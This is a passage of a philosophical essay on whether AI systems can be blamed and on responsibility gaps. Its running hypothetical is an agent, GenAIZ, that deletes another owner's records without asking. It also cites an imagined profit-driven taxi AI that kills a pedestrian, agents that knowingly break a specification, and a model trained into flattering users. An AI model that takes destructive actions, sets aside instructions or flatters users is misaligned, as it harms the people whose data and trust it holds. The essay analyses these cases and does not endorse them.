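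Altehenger and colleagues don't want their argument to depend on machines making moral judgements or having emotions, so they need a less demanding condition that still distinguishes indifference from malfunction.

### Indifference as a missing desire

They find it in Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this account, to care about something is to desire it intrinsically, or for its own sake. An agent is blameworthy for an act if the act is explained by an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or by the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good. The explanation must also show why the act made sense given what the agent did want. A combat drone whose only desire in battle is to kill people, whether or not they are legitimate targets, would show ill will. Tesber shows a lack of good will, which is close to what Strawson meant by indifference.

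The missing desire can be for anything there is some moral reason to do, such as relieving suffering, telling the truth or not killing people, and need not be for morality as a whole. Tesber wants only profit when it is on the road, so it has no desire to avoid killing people.

Every agent lacks countless desires, and most of these absences don't explain what it does. Altehenger and colleagues borrow a comparison from Arpaly and Schroeder. It makes sense to say that crops failed because the rains did not come, but not that they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to Earth, although eternal life would have saved them. This is because rain might easily have come. In the same way, a missing desire explains an act only if the agent might easily have had it and would then have acted differently. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber meets this condition, because its designers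 could have given it a desire to avoid killing people, or it could have learned one, and it would then have stopped.

This condition has odd results. Suppose two taxis both run the man over for Tesber's reasons, but engineers could give the first a concern for pedestrians in an afternoon and would have to rebuild the second from scratch. Under the condition, only the first shows a lack of good will, because only the first could easily have had the missing desire, even though neither gave any weight to the man's life.

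Psychopaths raise a similar difficulty for this condition. Altehenger and colleagues point out that many philosophers consider psychopaths blameworthy in the relevant sense. But someone born unable to care about other people could not easily have cared about them, so the condition would exempt him from blame.

The condition also closely links blaming Tesber to blaming its designers. If the designers could easily have installed the desire, they could easily have prevented the death. Altehenger and colleagues accept that designers and users may be blameworthy too.

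### Whether a trained system has desires

The argument assumes that Tesber has desires, which is easy to grant because the story describes Tesber in terms of goals, learning and inference. Altehenger and colleagues check this assumption against four theories of desire. Three of the theories favour it for Tesber, but the case is less secure for an agent built on a language model.

On the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber has that disposition toward profit. Altehenger and colleagues reject the objection that Tesber has no real beliefs because beliefs must play a part in producing speech. They answer that this requirement would also deny desires to infants and most animals. GenAIZ can produce speech, so the objection doesn't apply to it, but it may lack a stable disposition. Suppose it protects other people's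 files when its instructions describe it as a careful assistant and deletes them when they describe it as a fast one. It would then seem disposed to fit its assigned role, with no settled desire about the files.

According to a related theory, a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour. In animals, the function comes from evolution or learning, and most defenders of the theory allow that it can also come from a designer. GenAIZ's desires would then depend on what its training selected for. If training favoured finishing tasks, GenAIZ may have a state whose function is to get tasks finished and none whose function is to protect bystanders. This theory is the most favourable to V.

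Arpaly and Schroeder prefer a theory of desire based on reward. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate it with Louis, who is learning to dance with Ella. When she smiles at a correct step, his brain releases a learning signal that makes him more likely to repeat the step. Because his learning system treats smiles as a reward, on this theory he intrinsically desires that people smile at him. Many AI systems learn from rewards in a similar way, and Altehenger and colleagues imagine that Tesber does too, with profit as its reward.

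But developers usually fix a language model's internal settings before release, so no reward signal changes them while the model works on a customer's server. Read strictly, the theory implies that such a model has no intrinsic desires when it deletes the files. It would then lack every good desire, but it would also lack any desire that made the deletion sensible, and the account of blame requires such a desire. So the theory of desire that accompanies Arpaly and Schroeder's account of blame gives the least support for blaming GenAIZ. An agent that kept learning from rewards while in use would be a better candidate for blame.

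On the remaining theory, desires are dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. Altehenger and colleagues note that nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on, so nobody can rule out that a machine has those properties. V therefore has reason to keep an open mind, but no basis for an accusation.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which combine a language model with beliefs, goals and plans written in ordinary language, do have beliefs and desires. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking takes place in an inner code structured like a language, and the paper argues that for these agents the code is English. It concedes that psychofunctionalists, who define mental states by the inner organisation that psychology discovers, may deny that systems so different from humans have beliefs and desires.

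If GenAIZ's desires are sentences of this kind, U supplied the main one when he asked it to fix his website. U or Z Inc. could have written the missing sentence, about leaving other people's data alone, so GenAIZ's apparent indifference may be an omission by one of them. Also, a written goal would count as a desire only if it drove what GenAIZ did, and a model's written reasoning does not always match the causes of its behaviour.

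Functionalists generally hold that what a state is made of does not matter. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies this view to AI, stating that a system has desires if it has states that play the same causal role as human desires. The paper treats whether current models meet this condition as a more complex issue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. It considers Grindrod's argument that a model's words refer to things in the world, but maintains that even if they do, the model need not be referring to anything intentionally. GenAIZ's statement that the data was irrelevant could therefore be meaningful, and false, without expressing an attitude toward V.

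In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) rejects AI responsibility altogether. He argues that a responsible agent must own its commitments and have intentionality that does not derive from anyone else's, whereas a language model only maps inputs to probable outputs. This argument is not decisive, because a complete description of a person's neurons would not show that she had no reasons for what she did. But Keshet's point about randomness matters for testing GenAIZ. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software usually then picks one partly at random, which is called sampling. If GenAIZ asks before deleting in three runs out of ten, it might easily have asked in the other seven. But a different random draw could explain the difference, so the result does not show that GenAIZ might easily have cared.

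On balance, it is reasonable to credit a system like Tesber with desires if one accepts a functionalist theory. Crediting GenAIZ with desires would require evidence that it has an aim that shapes what it does and stays the same when its instructions are reworded. The facts of V's case provide no such evidence.

### Objections and the limit of the conclusion

Small children, dogs and rattlesnakes also want things and lack moral desires, so the account might seem to make them blameworthy. Altehenger and colleagues reply that biology prevents a toddler or a dog from easily acquiring a desire to avoid killing people, whereas nothing similar restricts what an AI system can desire. They add that, even if this reply fails, it would not be so bad for children and animals to be blameworthy in the mild sense intended. The first reply depends on the condition that gave odd results for the two taxis.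 The second is safer, but it shows that their kind of blame involves little.

They also consider the objection that blaming machines is too counterintuitive. They reply that, even if it is, their argument shows that either an attractive account of responsibility or some influential theories of desire must be false. That is a fair answer in philosophy, but it won't help V, who needs to know which of the two is false.

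Altehenger and colleagues have a stronger answer to Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about engineered values. They imagine that evil neuroscientists made Travis ruthless. It might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless, and running over the man would still express his ruthlessness. A major objection comes from the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who argued in 2021 that without sentience, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, algorithms have no desires and no quality of will. Altehenger and colleagues reject this but leave it largely unanswered, saying they lack the space to discuss it in detail.

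All of these replies defend blame in the attributability sense, which Altehenger and colleagues define as a negative moral evaluation of the agent combined with disapproval. They say it involves no anger, resentment or indignation. It also doesn't imply that the agent deserves punishment or owes anyone an explanation. If their argument succeeds completely, the family of the man in the lane may judge Tesber ruthless and disapprove of what it did. The argument doesn't address whether the family may resent Tesber, which is a question about accountability.

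Some philosophers, including Angela Smith and Matthew Talbert, would reject this separation because they think attributability is the only kind of responsibility. On their view, an agent blameworthy in that sense is blameworthy in every sense that matters. Combined with the desire-based account, this view could be used to argue that resentment toward V is fitting. Altehenger and colleagues don't make that argument because the combination seems to have implausible implications. Presumably, one is that toddlers are fully blameworthy, if they turn out to meet the desire-based account's condition.

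### Accounts that go beyond disapproval

Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson-King come closest to defending resentment of present machines. As Altehenger and colleagues describe their 2023 article, they argue that some decision-making algorithms show too little care for certain groups, and that resentment and indignation can be fitting responses. They base this care on an algorithm's tendency to treat some things as evaluatively significant, and they do not think Arpaly and Schroeder's account applies to such algorithms. The article gives people who face unfair decisions a way to describe what is wrong with those decisions. But a tendency to weigh one group's errors more lightly may be only a pattern in the output. Even if that tendency counts as a kind of regard, the algorithm must also be able to receive a demand for resentment to be fitting.

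Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, take that requirement seriously. Following Strawson and Hieronymi, they hold that full members of the moral community must be able to have reactive attitudes, recognise other people's reactive attitudes as demands for regard, and respond to those demands. Whether a capacity is adequate depends on what is ordinary among the community's actual members, hence the term "statistically responsible". To be responsible in this sense, an AI system must really have these capacities, and people must also be disposed to resent it.

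Smith and Vickers conclude that only strong AI, which would have an inner life and real emotions, could be responsible. Weak AI, which imitates human behaviour but has no will, is exempt, like a coffee table that someone has banged a knee on. They thought strong AI was a long way off, so their paper does not support resenting GenAIZ.

Smith and Vickers illustrate the point with Winston, the AI assistant in Dan Brown's novel *Origin*. Winston arranges its owner's public assassination because this is the most efficient way to make his announcement go viral. They say that Winston is not a responsible agent because it has no empathy and cannot understand the moral implications. On Arpaly and Schroeder's account, however, Winston could be blameworthy precisely because it doesn't care about its owner's life. The two verdicts are compatible if the first concerns resentment and the second disapproval,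 since someone could think Winston ruthless and still see no point in demanding anything of it.

The weakest part of Smith and Vickers's account is how it would identify strong AI. They compare the problem with research on octopuses, in which a scientist should credit an animal with a humanlike capacity only if nothing else explains its behaviour. That precaution is sensible for octopuses, but imitation could explain almost any apology or protest from a model trained on human writing, so a system that really had the capacities might never pass. Smith and Vickers also say that we cannot look inside an AI system, any more than inside our neighbours, but the introspection experiments now provide evidence beyond behaviour.

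Their requirement that the target have emotions is also open to dispute. They argue that emotions partly make up the reactive attitudes, which shows that V needs emotions to resent GenAIZ. Showing that GenAIZ needs emotions to deserve that resentment takes a further argument. Even if GenAIZ does need emotions, it might not need feelings. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects the common argument that machines cannot have emotions because they lack a capacity for feelings, though he doesn't claim to show decisively that machines can have emotions.

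Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, asks which of the ways people hold each other responsible could work on machines, rather than trying to widen the concept of agency to include them. Companies offer a precedent, since courts fine them even though a company could not plausibly respond to punishment as a guilty person would. This approach offers a workable practice that does not require machines to be conscious. But Tigard admits that it departs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to human beings, and that philosophers such as Wallace will find it unsatisfying. It might justify correcting or restricting GenAIZ after the deletion, but it gives V no reason to think that the deletion showed disregard for him.

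In *Robots and reactive attitudes*, Antill (2024) argues that a functionally sophisticated AI system could be a proper object of reactive attitudes such as love, and so of moral concern, without being conscious. Even if he is right, resentment needs its own defence, because parents can fittingly love a newborn even though nobody could fittingly resent one. Much of the recent work listed in *Artificial Persons* (2026) likewise concerns whether AI systems without consciousness could have welfare or moral standing, but a system to which people owed consideration might owe them nothing in return.

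The philosopher Jen Semler's argument is more directly relevant to blame. According to MINT's *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, a short summary of her article, she holds that action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding could all exist without consciousness. She concludes that a non-conscious moral agent is plausible, which weakens one reason for exempting machines from blame. V would still have to show that GenAIZ has these capacities and failed to use them on his behalf.

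### With and without an instruction to ask

In the case by Nguyen and colleagues, nobody told GenAIZ to ask before deleting anything. Nothing in the case shows that GenAIZ detected anyone the deletion could harm, whereas Tesber, in the taxi case, detected the man in the road.

Suppose GenAIZ had strongly wanted not to destroy other people's records but had still been sure that the old data was useless. It would have deleted the data anyway, so its mistaken belief, rather than a lack of that desire, would explain the deletion.

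A technician might still be to blame, because failing to check can itself show a lack of care. The same could be true of GenAIZ if it had some reason to check, such as having read orders for laptops on a restaurant's server. Without evidence that it noticed such a sign, V can say that it made a dangerous assumption, but not that it disregarded him.

Suppose U had added, "Ask me before you delete anything," and GenAIZ deleted the data anyway. The excuse that nobody had told it to ask would no longer apply, but GenAIZ could have failed to ask without being indifferent. During a long task, the instruction may have dropped out of the text the model could still use, or GenAIZ may have taken it to cover web pages and not old order records. Its logs would show indifference if they recorded that it had noted the instruction, worked out that asking would cause a delay and deleted the data without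 asking.

Even that would primarily show disregard for U, who gave the instruction. If GenAIZ didn't know that anyone else used the server, V would have some basis for indignation on U's behalf, assuming GenAIZ is a proper target at all, but not for resentment on his own. Obedience wouldn't show regard for V either, since an agent that asked only because U had told it to would protect V's files without any concern for V.

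| What the evidence shows | What it supports |
|---|---|
| No instruction, and no sign that GenAIZ registered another owner | A mistake, with no disregard shown |
| No instruction, but GenAIZ registered that another business needed the files | Indifference to V, if GenAIZ has desires |
| An instruction that GenAIZ lost or misread | A failure of memory or interpretation |
| An instruction that GenAIZ noted and set aside to save time | Disregard for U, and for V only if GenAIZ registered that someone else might lose data |

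An investigator who reruns the task to test GenAIZ's explanation could also separate these possibilities by varying both the instruction and the file labels. Each version needs many runs, because sampling causes some variation by itself. If GenAIZ reliably asks before deleting files that carry V's name, ignorance probably explains the original deletion. If it asks only when U tells it to, and otherwise deletes clearly labelled files, V's interests do not affect its choice. Someone who accepts that GenAIZ has desires could then fairly call it indifferent to other people's property and disapprove of it for that. To justify resenting it, V would also need to show that GenAIZ could have understood and met his demand for better treatment.

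## Deciding whether to blame a system that does not deserve it

Suppose V accepts that GenAIZ is exempt from blame, or that the deletion showed no disregard for him. He may still want to call it reckless, in a message to it or in front of other people. Some effects of blaming might not depend on whether the judgement it expresses is true. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue for blaming machines because of those effects. They also co-wrote the defence of Tesber's blameworthiness, but here they leave open whether any machine is blameworthy.

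The argument's first premise is that blame has several valuable functions, meaning good things that it does. The second is that people have a pro tanto reason to blame a new kind of target if doing so would still serve enough of those functions. A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something, but other reasons can outweigh it. Blame here includes open anger, unspoken resentment and calmly unfriending someone.

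Altehenger and Menges do not say how many functions are enough, and their second premise is about a whole practice. A practice can be worth having even if one use of it is pointless, so V has to ask what each function would achieve in his case.

### Retribution and changing behaviour

Retribution is the one function of blame that does not carry over to AI systems. Retributivists think it is good in itself for a guilty party to suffer some harm. Altehenger and Menges reject that idea and also doubt that blame could harm a machine. To harm a machine, blame would have to cause bad experiences, frustrate a desire, set back an interest or lower the machine's quality of life. They think present and near-future systems probably aren't conscious. Such systems may have desires, but assuming that blame generally frustrates them would take a lot of anthropomorphism.

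Changing the target's behaviour looks more promising. The system would have to recognise blame and adjust to it, and Altehenger and Menges imagine two ways this could happen. In one, the system alerts a human supervisor after registering a number of blaming responses, and the supervisor judges whether they are appropriate and reprograms it. In the other, developers train the system on a large database of blame, and it then learns from new instances by itself. They also see two advantages over blaming people. A machine would not respond by blaming someone else, and weakness of will could not stop it from acting on a lesson it had learned. The second advantage now looks doubtful, because the agents described earlier recognised they were breaking a specification and did so anyway.

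An angry message to a language-model agent becomes part of the text the model works from. It can change what the agent does for the rest of that session, but usually not afterward unless the product stores something. Users notice this. In *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, De Ruiter (2026) interviewed eleven people with close ties to AI companions on ChatGPT or the app Replika. One of them, Sabrina, explained her companion's lapses by saying that OpenAI "made you forget between threads".

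A negative rating goes to the company, which decides whether to use it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had begun to flatter users. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped weaken the signal that had limited flattery. The ratings changed the model only because OpenAI chose to train on them, and the result was not what a dissatisfied user would have wanted.

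This is closer to the first of the two imagined routes, with a company in the supervisor's place. V's rebuke can affect the next customer's server only if someone at Z Inc. collects it, understands it and acts on it. A fault report giving the time, the files and the system's failure to ask for consent would be more useful for this than an insult.

According to *Find the Gap*, a victim's indignation can also move a human wrongdoer to make sure the harm never happens again, partly through shame or remorse, whereas autonomous systems neither feel moral emotions nor respond to other people's. The claim that they don't respond is too strong for language models, whose replies do change when a user is angry, though a change in tone is much less than a lasting resolve to ask before deleting.

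### Conversation, protest and signalling

Blame can also start a conversation about what was wrong with an act. If you blame a friend for a mean joke about you, she learns that you found it unacceptable, and she can explain herself or ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges thought that AI systems could not yet take part in such a conversation, because they could not explain or justify their decisions. An AI agent that deletes something can now at least discuss it, though its explanation may not match what caused the deletion.

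Their main argument does not depend on the machine replying. People still discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who can't answer, and those discussions help the living respond better to moral reasons. In the same way, people could talk to each other about a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety.

Jefferson observes in *Blaming the dead* that if blame by definition aims to communicate with wrongdoers or improve them, nobody can blame the dead. So anyone who thinks that people do blame dead slaveholders has to accept that blame doesn't need a listener. But the comparison doesn't show that blame can do without a wrongdoer, because the slaveholders were responsible agents when they acted, whereas GenAIZ, if it is exempt, never was one. V and his customers can have a useful conversation about the deletion without treating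 GenAIZ as the guilty party.

Blame can also still serve as protest when the system does not deserve it. The philosophers Matthew Talbert and Angela Smith hold that blame puts on record that the victim should not have been treated that way. People can protest against a dictator who will never hear of it, and Altehenger and Menges think that pedestrians can likewise stand up for their safety by protesting against the car's priorities. V could say, "My records were not yours to delete," and mean it as a statement of his own standing. However, a protest against a machine's priorities also raises the question of who set them.

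The best case for blaming the machine directly is that blame sends a signal to other people. David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas argue that it shows them which norms the blamer cares about. Someone who angrily objects to a colleague's racist joke shows everyone present that she rejects racism, and shows the joke's target that she is on his side. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who objects on the spot can reassure the customers it passed over, even if the robot understands nothing, whereas a letter to the manufacturer the following week could not.

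### Managing a relationship

The last function comes from T. M. Scanlon, who thinks that to blame someone is to recognize that they have impaired a relationship and to revise one's own attitudes accordingly. Altehenger and Menges adapt an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. The butler Stevens draws up the staff plan carelessly, so his employer gives the job to someone else. If an AI system replaced Stevens and started searching the internet for deals instead of working on the plan, the household would stop relying on it and perhaps order another.

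Altehenger and Menges anticipate the objection that Stevens is a person, and they give examples of relationships in which the other party is not an individual human being. After a Greenpeace activist parachuted into a stadium in Munich before a Euro 2020 football match and injured two spectators, a donor could reasonably have sent Greenpeace a critical email or donated less for a while. Because Greenpeace still consists of people, they add that owners revise their relationships with pets that hurt them.

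V can withdraw his trust by refusing to give GenAIZ access to his files again and advising U to do the same. But it is hard to see why this should count as blame in any sense that matters to him, since a sensible person would also stop trusting a faulty ladder, and someone who takes the objective attitude toward GenAIZ would do the same as V.

There may be an attitude between the objective and the participant ones. Elizabeth Cargile Williams, in the Blog of the APA's *Rage Against the Machine*, describes resenting LinkedIn for its stream of notifications and feeling "manipulated and used". Williams suggests that people who respond this way are judging the values a machine's behaviour expresses, which goes beyond managing the machine but does not treat it as responsible. Williams also thinks the target of these responses varies. Anger at a supermarket checkout that keeps misjudging weights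 is largely anger at the shop's interest in preventing theft, while distaste for ChatGPT's output seems aimed more at the technology itself. V's anger could be of this intermediate kind. If so, it would be close to the disapproval that Altehenger and colleagues defend, and V could express it without claiming that GenAIZ owed him anything.

### The wrong kind of reason

Blaming a system because it is useful to do so may look like admiring the vain demon because it is safer to. Altehenger and Menges accept that usefulness is not enough to make blame fitting. They say that blame is fully appropriate only if it is fitting, deserved and permissible, and that when we blame children, good consequences may permit blame that the child does not fully deserve. They defend a practice of blame and the acts that belong to it.

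That reply works for things V can do on purpose, such as protesting or refusing further dealings, but it works badly for resentment, because he can't start resenting GenAIZ just by noticing that it would help. He could pretend to resent it, but Altehenger and Menges say that blame informs onlookers partly because it is quick and hard to fake. If people came to blame machines for effect, an outburst would reveal less about what they care about. Resentment that V keeps to himself doesn't start a conversation or reassure anyone. The usefulness of blame therefore gives him a reason to say certain things but hardly any reason to feel resentment.

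### Letting the culprit off

A second objection is that blaming a machine distracts from whoever is really at fault. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) discusses a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth. The families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm, nH Predict, systematically denied the patients care that their doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the public settled for blaming the algorithm, people would have less reason to find out which account is true.

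According to the families, UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate but kept using it, counting on fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. This accusation concerns a business decision, so it makes no sense to direct it at the algorithm.

Altehenger and Menges call the worry valid and give three answers. One is that they claimed only a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons can outweigh, so it may sometimes be right to blame only the designer or the company. This answer is consistent with their claim, but it concedes the cases that matter most to V, where there are people to investigate.

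They also say that sometimes nobody else is blameworthy, and then blaming the machine shields no one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold an AI agent itself accountable when it causes harm and has no identifiable owner. That may not be such a case, because an owner whom nobody can trace may still be at fault. In the days after an accident, victims rarely know whether anyone else is to blame, and if they assume that nobody is, they may stop looking.

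They also answer that blaming the machine can be worthwhile even when someone else is guilty and the blame does some damage. The culprit may be absent while the victim needs support immediately, as with the robot waiter. That is a good reason for the diner to speak up, but a weaker reason to accuse the robot, since saying "That's no way to treat people" would reassure the other customers just as well.

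How often blaming a machine shields people from blame is a question for experiments. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found that people in the United States, Japan and Germany were willing to hold humans responsible for harm caused by AI under their supervision. Killoran and Park suggest that public blame can also help locate the failure. They sort complaints into three kinds: "I don't know how it works" points to a lack of transparency, "I couldn't change what it decided" to a loss of human control, and "it should never allow that to happen" to a breach of shared norms. V's complaint that GenAIZ deleted his records without asking would lead an investigator to the missing consent step. But the scheme is a proposal, and angry people can be wrong about causes, so it helps only if someone investigates the complaint.

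### Whether blame could harm the machine

Blaming an innocent person is unfair largely because it hurts them. Altehenger and Menges argue that this concern does not apply to machines, since blame does not harm them. They say they are not denying machines moral status, but their argument requires that blame not set back anything that matters to the system, and some philosophers now dispute the grounds for assuming this. Antill thinks that a sophisticated system could merit moral concern without consciousness, and *AI Wellbeing* attributes real desires to language agents.

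The argument also has an internal tension, because the better blame is at changing a system, the harder it is to be sure that blame leaves the system unharmed. Altehenger and Menges say that something can be harmful by frustrating a desire, and they are sympathetic to the view that AI systems have desires. If blame worked as they hope and led a supervisor to alter a system's priorities, the system might lose the chance to get what it wanted.

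They could reply that the harm would come from the correction rather than the blame, and that people may correct a dangerous system whether or not they blame it. That seems right for GenAIZ, since one angry message is very unlikely to set back any interests it might have, and V's loss justifies changing how it handles files. Hours of abuse are harder to defend. They would add nothing to the protest or the signal, so even a small chance that the system has interests counts against them.

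### When a victim cannot place the blame

Andrew Rebera, a philosopher at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, considers victims who don't know where to direct their blame. In *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024), he argues that people make sense of an injury partly by regulating reactive attitudes such as resentment, keeping or dropping them as they learn more about what the other party did and why. Someone hurt on a crowded bus may feel resentment at first, then look around and see that it was an accident, so that by the time she drops the resentment she also understands what happened to her.

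AI agents can disrupt this process. De Ruiter recounts Rebera's example of a person hit by a self-driving car. The victim is first angry at the driver, but there is no driver. The car did in some sense choose to hit him, yet resenting a car seems out of place. The designers' choices led the car to do it, but they allowed an accident to happen and did not run anyone over themselves. The victim has no obvious way to confirm his resentment or to let it go.

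V is in much the same position. If he resents GenAIZ, people will tell him it is only software. U relied on V's assurance, Z Inc. had no duty to check who owned the files, and V himself ignored the emails about backups. Each of these points is reasonable, but V may still not know what to think about losing $100,000.

Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, call the result hermeneutic harm, defined as emotional and psychological pain caused by a prolonged inability to make sense of events in one's life. It is a secondary harm that adds to the original one, as trauma may follow a mugging. In their view, people make sense of an event by revising either their account of it or their expectations of how the world works until the two fit. Not knowing who was responsible can prevent this. Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was murdered in South Africa under apartheid, told the Truth and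 Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive."

An explanation may help, depending on who gives it and how. Rebera and colleagues imagine a business owner whose bank uses an AI system to reject her loan application. In one version, the bank emails her a huge data file that she can't interpret. In another, a manager goes through the application with her, answers her objections and suggests other sources of credit. She still gets no loan, and may still think the criteria unfair, but she can come to terms with the decision because someone has treated her with respect. But if a self-driving car deliberately hits a pedestrian to avoid a pile-up, the pedestrian might understand the calculation perfectly and still not accept that a machine should have been making it.

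Identifying a culprit would not always end the harm. Rebera holds that the harm can occur whether or not anyone is responsible, so V might learn that Z Inc. was at fault and still be at a loss.

The argument relies mostly on invented cases of AI harm, and there is little evidence yet of how often real victims suffer in this way. De Ruiter's interviews suggest that some people adjust their attitudes to machines quite well. Sabrina excuses her companion for forgetting things more easily than she excuses her husband, because she attributes the companion's lapses to its design. Georgia gets angry when her companion tells her something untrue, then reminds herself what it is and concludes that "that's my problem in some ways". Chloe, hurt by a disparaging remark, asked her companion whether it really saw her like that, although she could have pressed a button for a different answer. These few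 people were attached to their companions and suffered only small hurts, so they are a poor guide to V. But V also risks adopting Georgia's solution, because taking all the blame himself would settle the question and the two emails would make that easy to do.

Blaming GenAIZ would settle it as well. Rebera and colleagues say that when someone is trying to make sense of an event, the truth of an account matters less than whether it is coherent and fits the person's other beliefs. "The machine went mad" might therefore bring V real relief. That is a reason for his friends not to correct him right away, but his relief would depend on a mistake and might lead him to stop trying to find out what happened. Rebera and colleagues also warn that emphasising satisfying explanations could help bad actors deceive people. They suggest clearer lines of responsibility, and organisations that support victims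 regardless of how the harm arose. Explanations alone may not change whom people blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found that whether a system was explainable made no difference to how much people blamed it, its developers or its users.

### What to say about the deletion

While the session is still open, V has most to gain from asking GenAIZ which files it deleted, when, and what it identified them as. He should also tell it to stop and touch nothing else. Adding that it had no business deleting his records does no harm and may help him recognise that he has a grievance. But the same complaint is more useful in a letter to Z Inc., sent with the logs and a question about why the agent could delete months of data without anyone's consent. He also has reason to ask U why he never mentioned the other files. *Technological Answerability and the Severance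 Problem* points out that expressing a reaction is often a way to seek recognition, an apology and a change in behaviour. People can give V all three in a form that lasts beyond the session.

A bystander, such as another shopkeeper on the street, has a reason to show V that he is not alone. The bystander can do that by saying, "It should never have wiped your records without asking," which is true as a statement about how such a system ought to work. Saying that the AI had gone rogue would be less helpful, because GenAIZ did what its design allowed and "rogue" suggests that nobody could have prevented it. The bystander need not mention on the day that V should have turned on the backups.

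A spokesperson for Z Inc. can say almost the same words as the shopkeeper with a very different effect. Saying "Our AI made a serious mistake" requires little of the company, so it shows little commitment to V's interests, and it directs his anger toward the AI, the one party that can't compensate him. In Nguyen and colleagues' case, the company could easily have required consent before deletion. The spokesperson can say so without admitting to a breach of duty: "We built GenAIZ so that it could delete files without asking. We are changing that, and this is the person who will help you recover what you can." V may still resent the company, but he will know who made the decision and whom to ask about it.

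## Finding the people and companies who can fairly be blamed

V may know whom to ask about the deletion but not whether any of them deserves his resentment. GenAIZ, which picked the files, is exempt from it. U relied on V's assurance about the server, and Z Inc. had no duty to check who owned the data. If it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible, V's loss falls into a responsibility gap.

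### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap*, a 2004 article about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whether to try the programmers, the officer who sent the aircraft, the machine or nobody.

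Taken together, the two articles support this argument.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. The people who build an autonomous machine cannot foresee its behaviour in new circumstances, and the people who use it do not control its choices.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either group responsible for those choices.
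4. The machine is not responsible either, because a responsible agent must be open to punishment, and nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that autonomous machines do.
6. Somebody ought to be responsible for harm that serious, which is a reason not to use such machines.

Most of the first three steps come from Matthias. Sparrow adds that blaming programmers for an autonomous weapon would be like blaming parents for what their children do after they leave home. The fourth step is also his, as is the sixth in the case of war. Switching off or reprogramming the weapon might protect people, but he thinks it would not count as punishment unless the weapon suffered. He holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and so concludes that deploying these weapons is unethical.

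The claim about suffering is as doubtful here as it was in the theory of resentment. But GenAIZ is exempt for other reasons, so the dispute that matters to V is about the builders and users.

The claim that builders lack foresight also needs adjusting for current agents. Matthias was writing about machines that keep changing their own rules during use, whereas developers usually fix a language model's settings before release. The model's behaviour is still hard to predict, because its tasks vary widely and it picks words partly at random. Z Inc. could not have known that GenAIZ would erase V's orders that week, but it could have run thousands of jobs on cluttered test servers and counted how often the agent deleted files without asking. Similarly, a bus company is expected to know that bald tyres make crashes more likely, even though it can't predict which journey will end in one.

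### Ordinary fault and control

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer reject the first step as it stands in their 2018 chapter, *Technologically Blurred Accountability?*. They argue that everyday ideas of responsibility are adequate for most of these cases, because people already blame each other for negligence and recklessness. A reckless person knows of a risk and takes it without good reason, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that she should have noticed. Either can be blamed without having foreseen the particular harm.

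A fatal accident in 2018 fits this pattern. A self-driving car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road with her bicycle. Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel, had been streaming a television show, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. Nobody had to decide whether the car was an agent in order to see what was wrong with watching television. (Legal negligence has tests of its own, which need not match the moral ones.)

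Under the same approach, V has a stronger complaint against Z Inc. than the stipulations in his case suggest. The company had no duty to check who owned the files, but V can object that GenAIZ could delete months of records without asking anyone. If people at Z Inc. considered this danger and left out a consent request to save users a click, they were reckless. If they never thought of it, they were probably negligent, because losing data is an obvious risk of any tool that deletes data.

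Johannes Himmelreich denies that users lack control. His 2019 article *Responsibility for Killer Robots* argues that a commander can have the control that responsibility requires even when the weapon chooses its own target. Roughly, control depends on whether the commander's decision makes the difference between harm and no harm. This seems right about control, but responsibility also depends on what the commander could know. U had control in this sense because he decided whether GenAIZ got the password. But he had no technical skills, and V had told him the server was in good hands, which excuses much of what he did.

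In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard replies that responsibility is a flexible practice that can extend to machines. He therefore resists the fourth step as well as the rigid conditions in the first. He is right that a machine that doesn't qualify for one kind of responsibility may still qualify for another, but that doesn't help V find out who disregarded him.

In *AI Responsibility Gap: Not New, Inevitable, Unproblematic* (2025), Huzeyfe Demirtas accepts that there is a gap but argues that it doesn't matter. Older technologies also cause harm for which nobody is responsible, so a gap is no special reason to avoid AI. This argument is convincing for isolated accidents, such as when a well-maintained lift fails because of a flaw no inspector could have found. It is less convincing if a company arranges its work so that no employee ever knows enough to be at fault, but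 the company can then be blamed for that arrangement, so there is no real gap.

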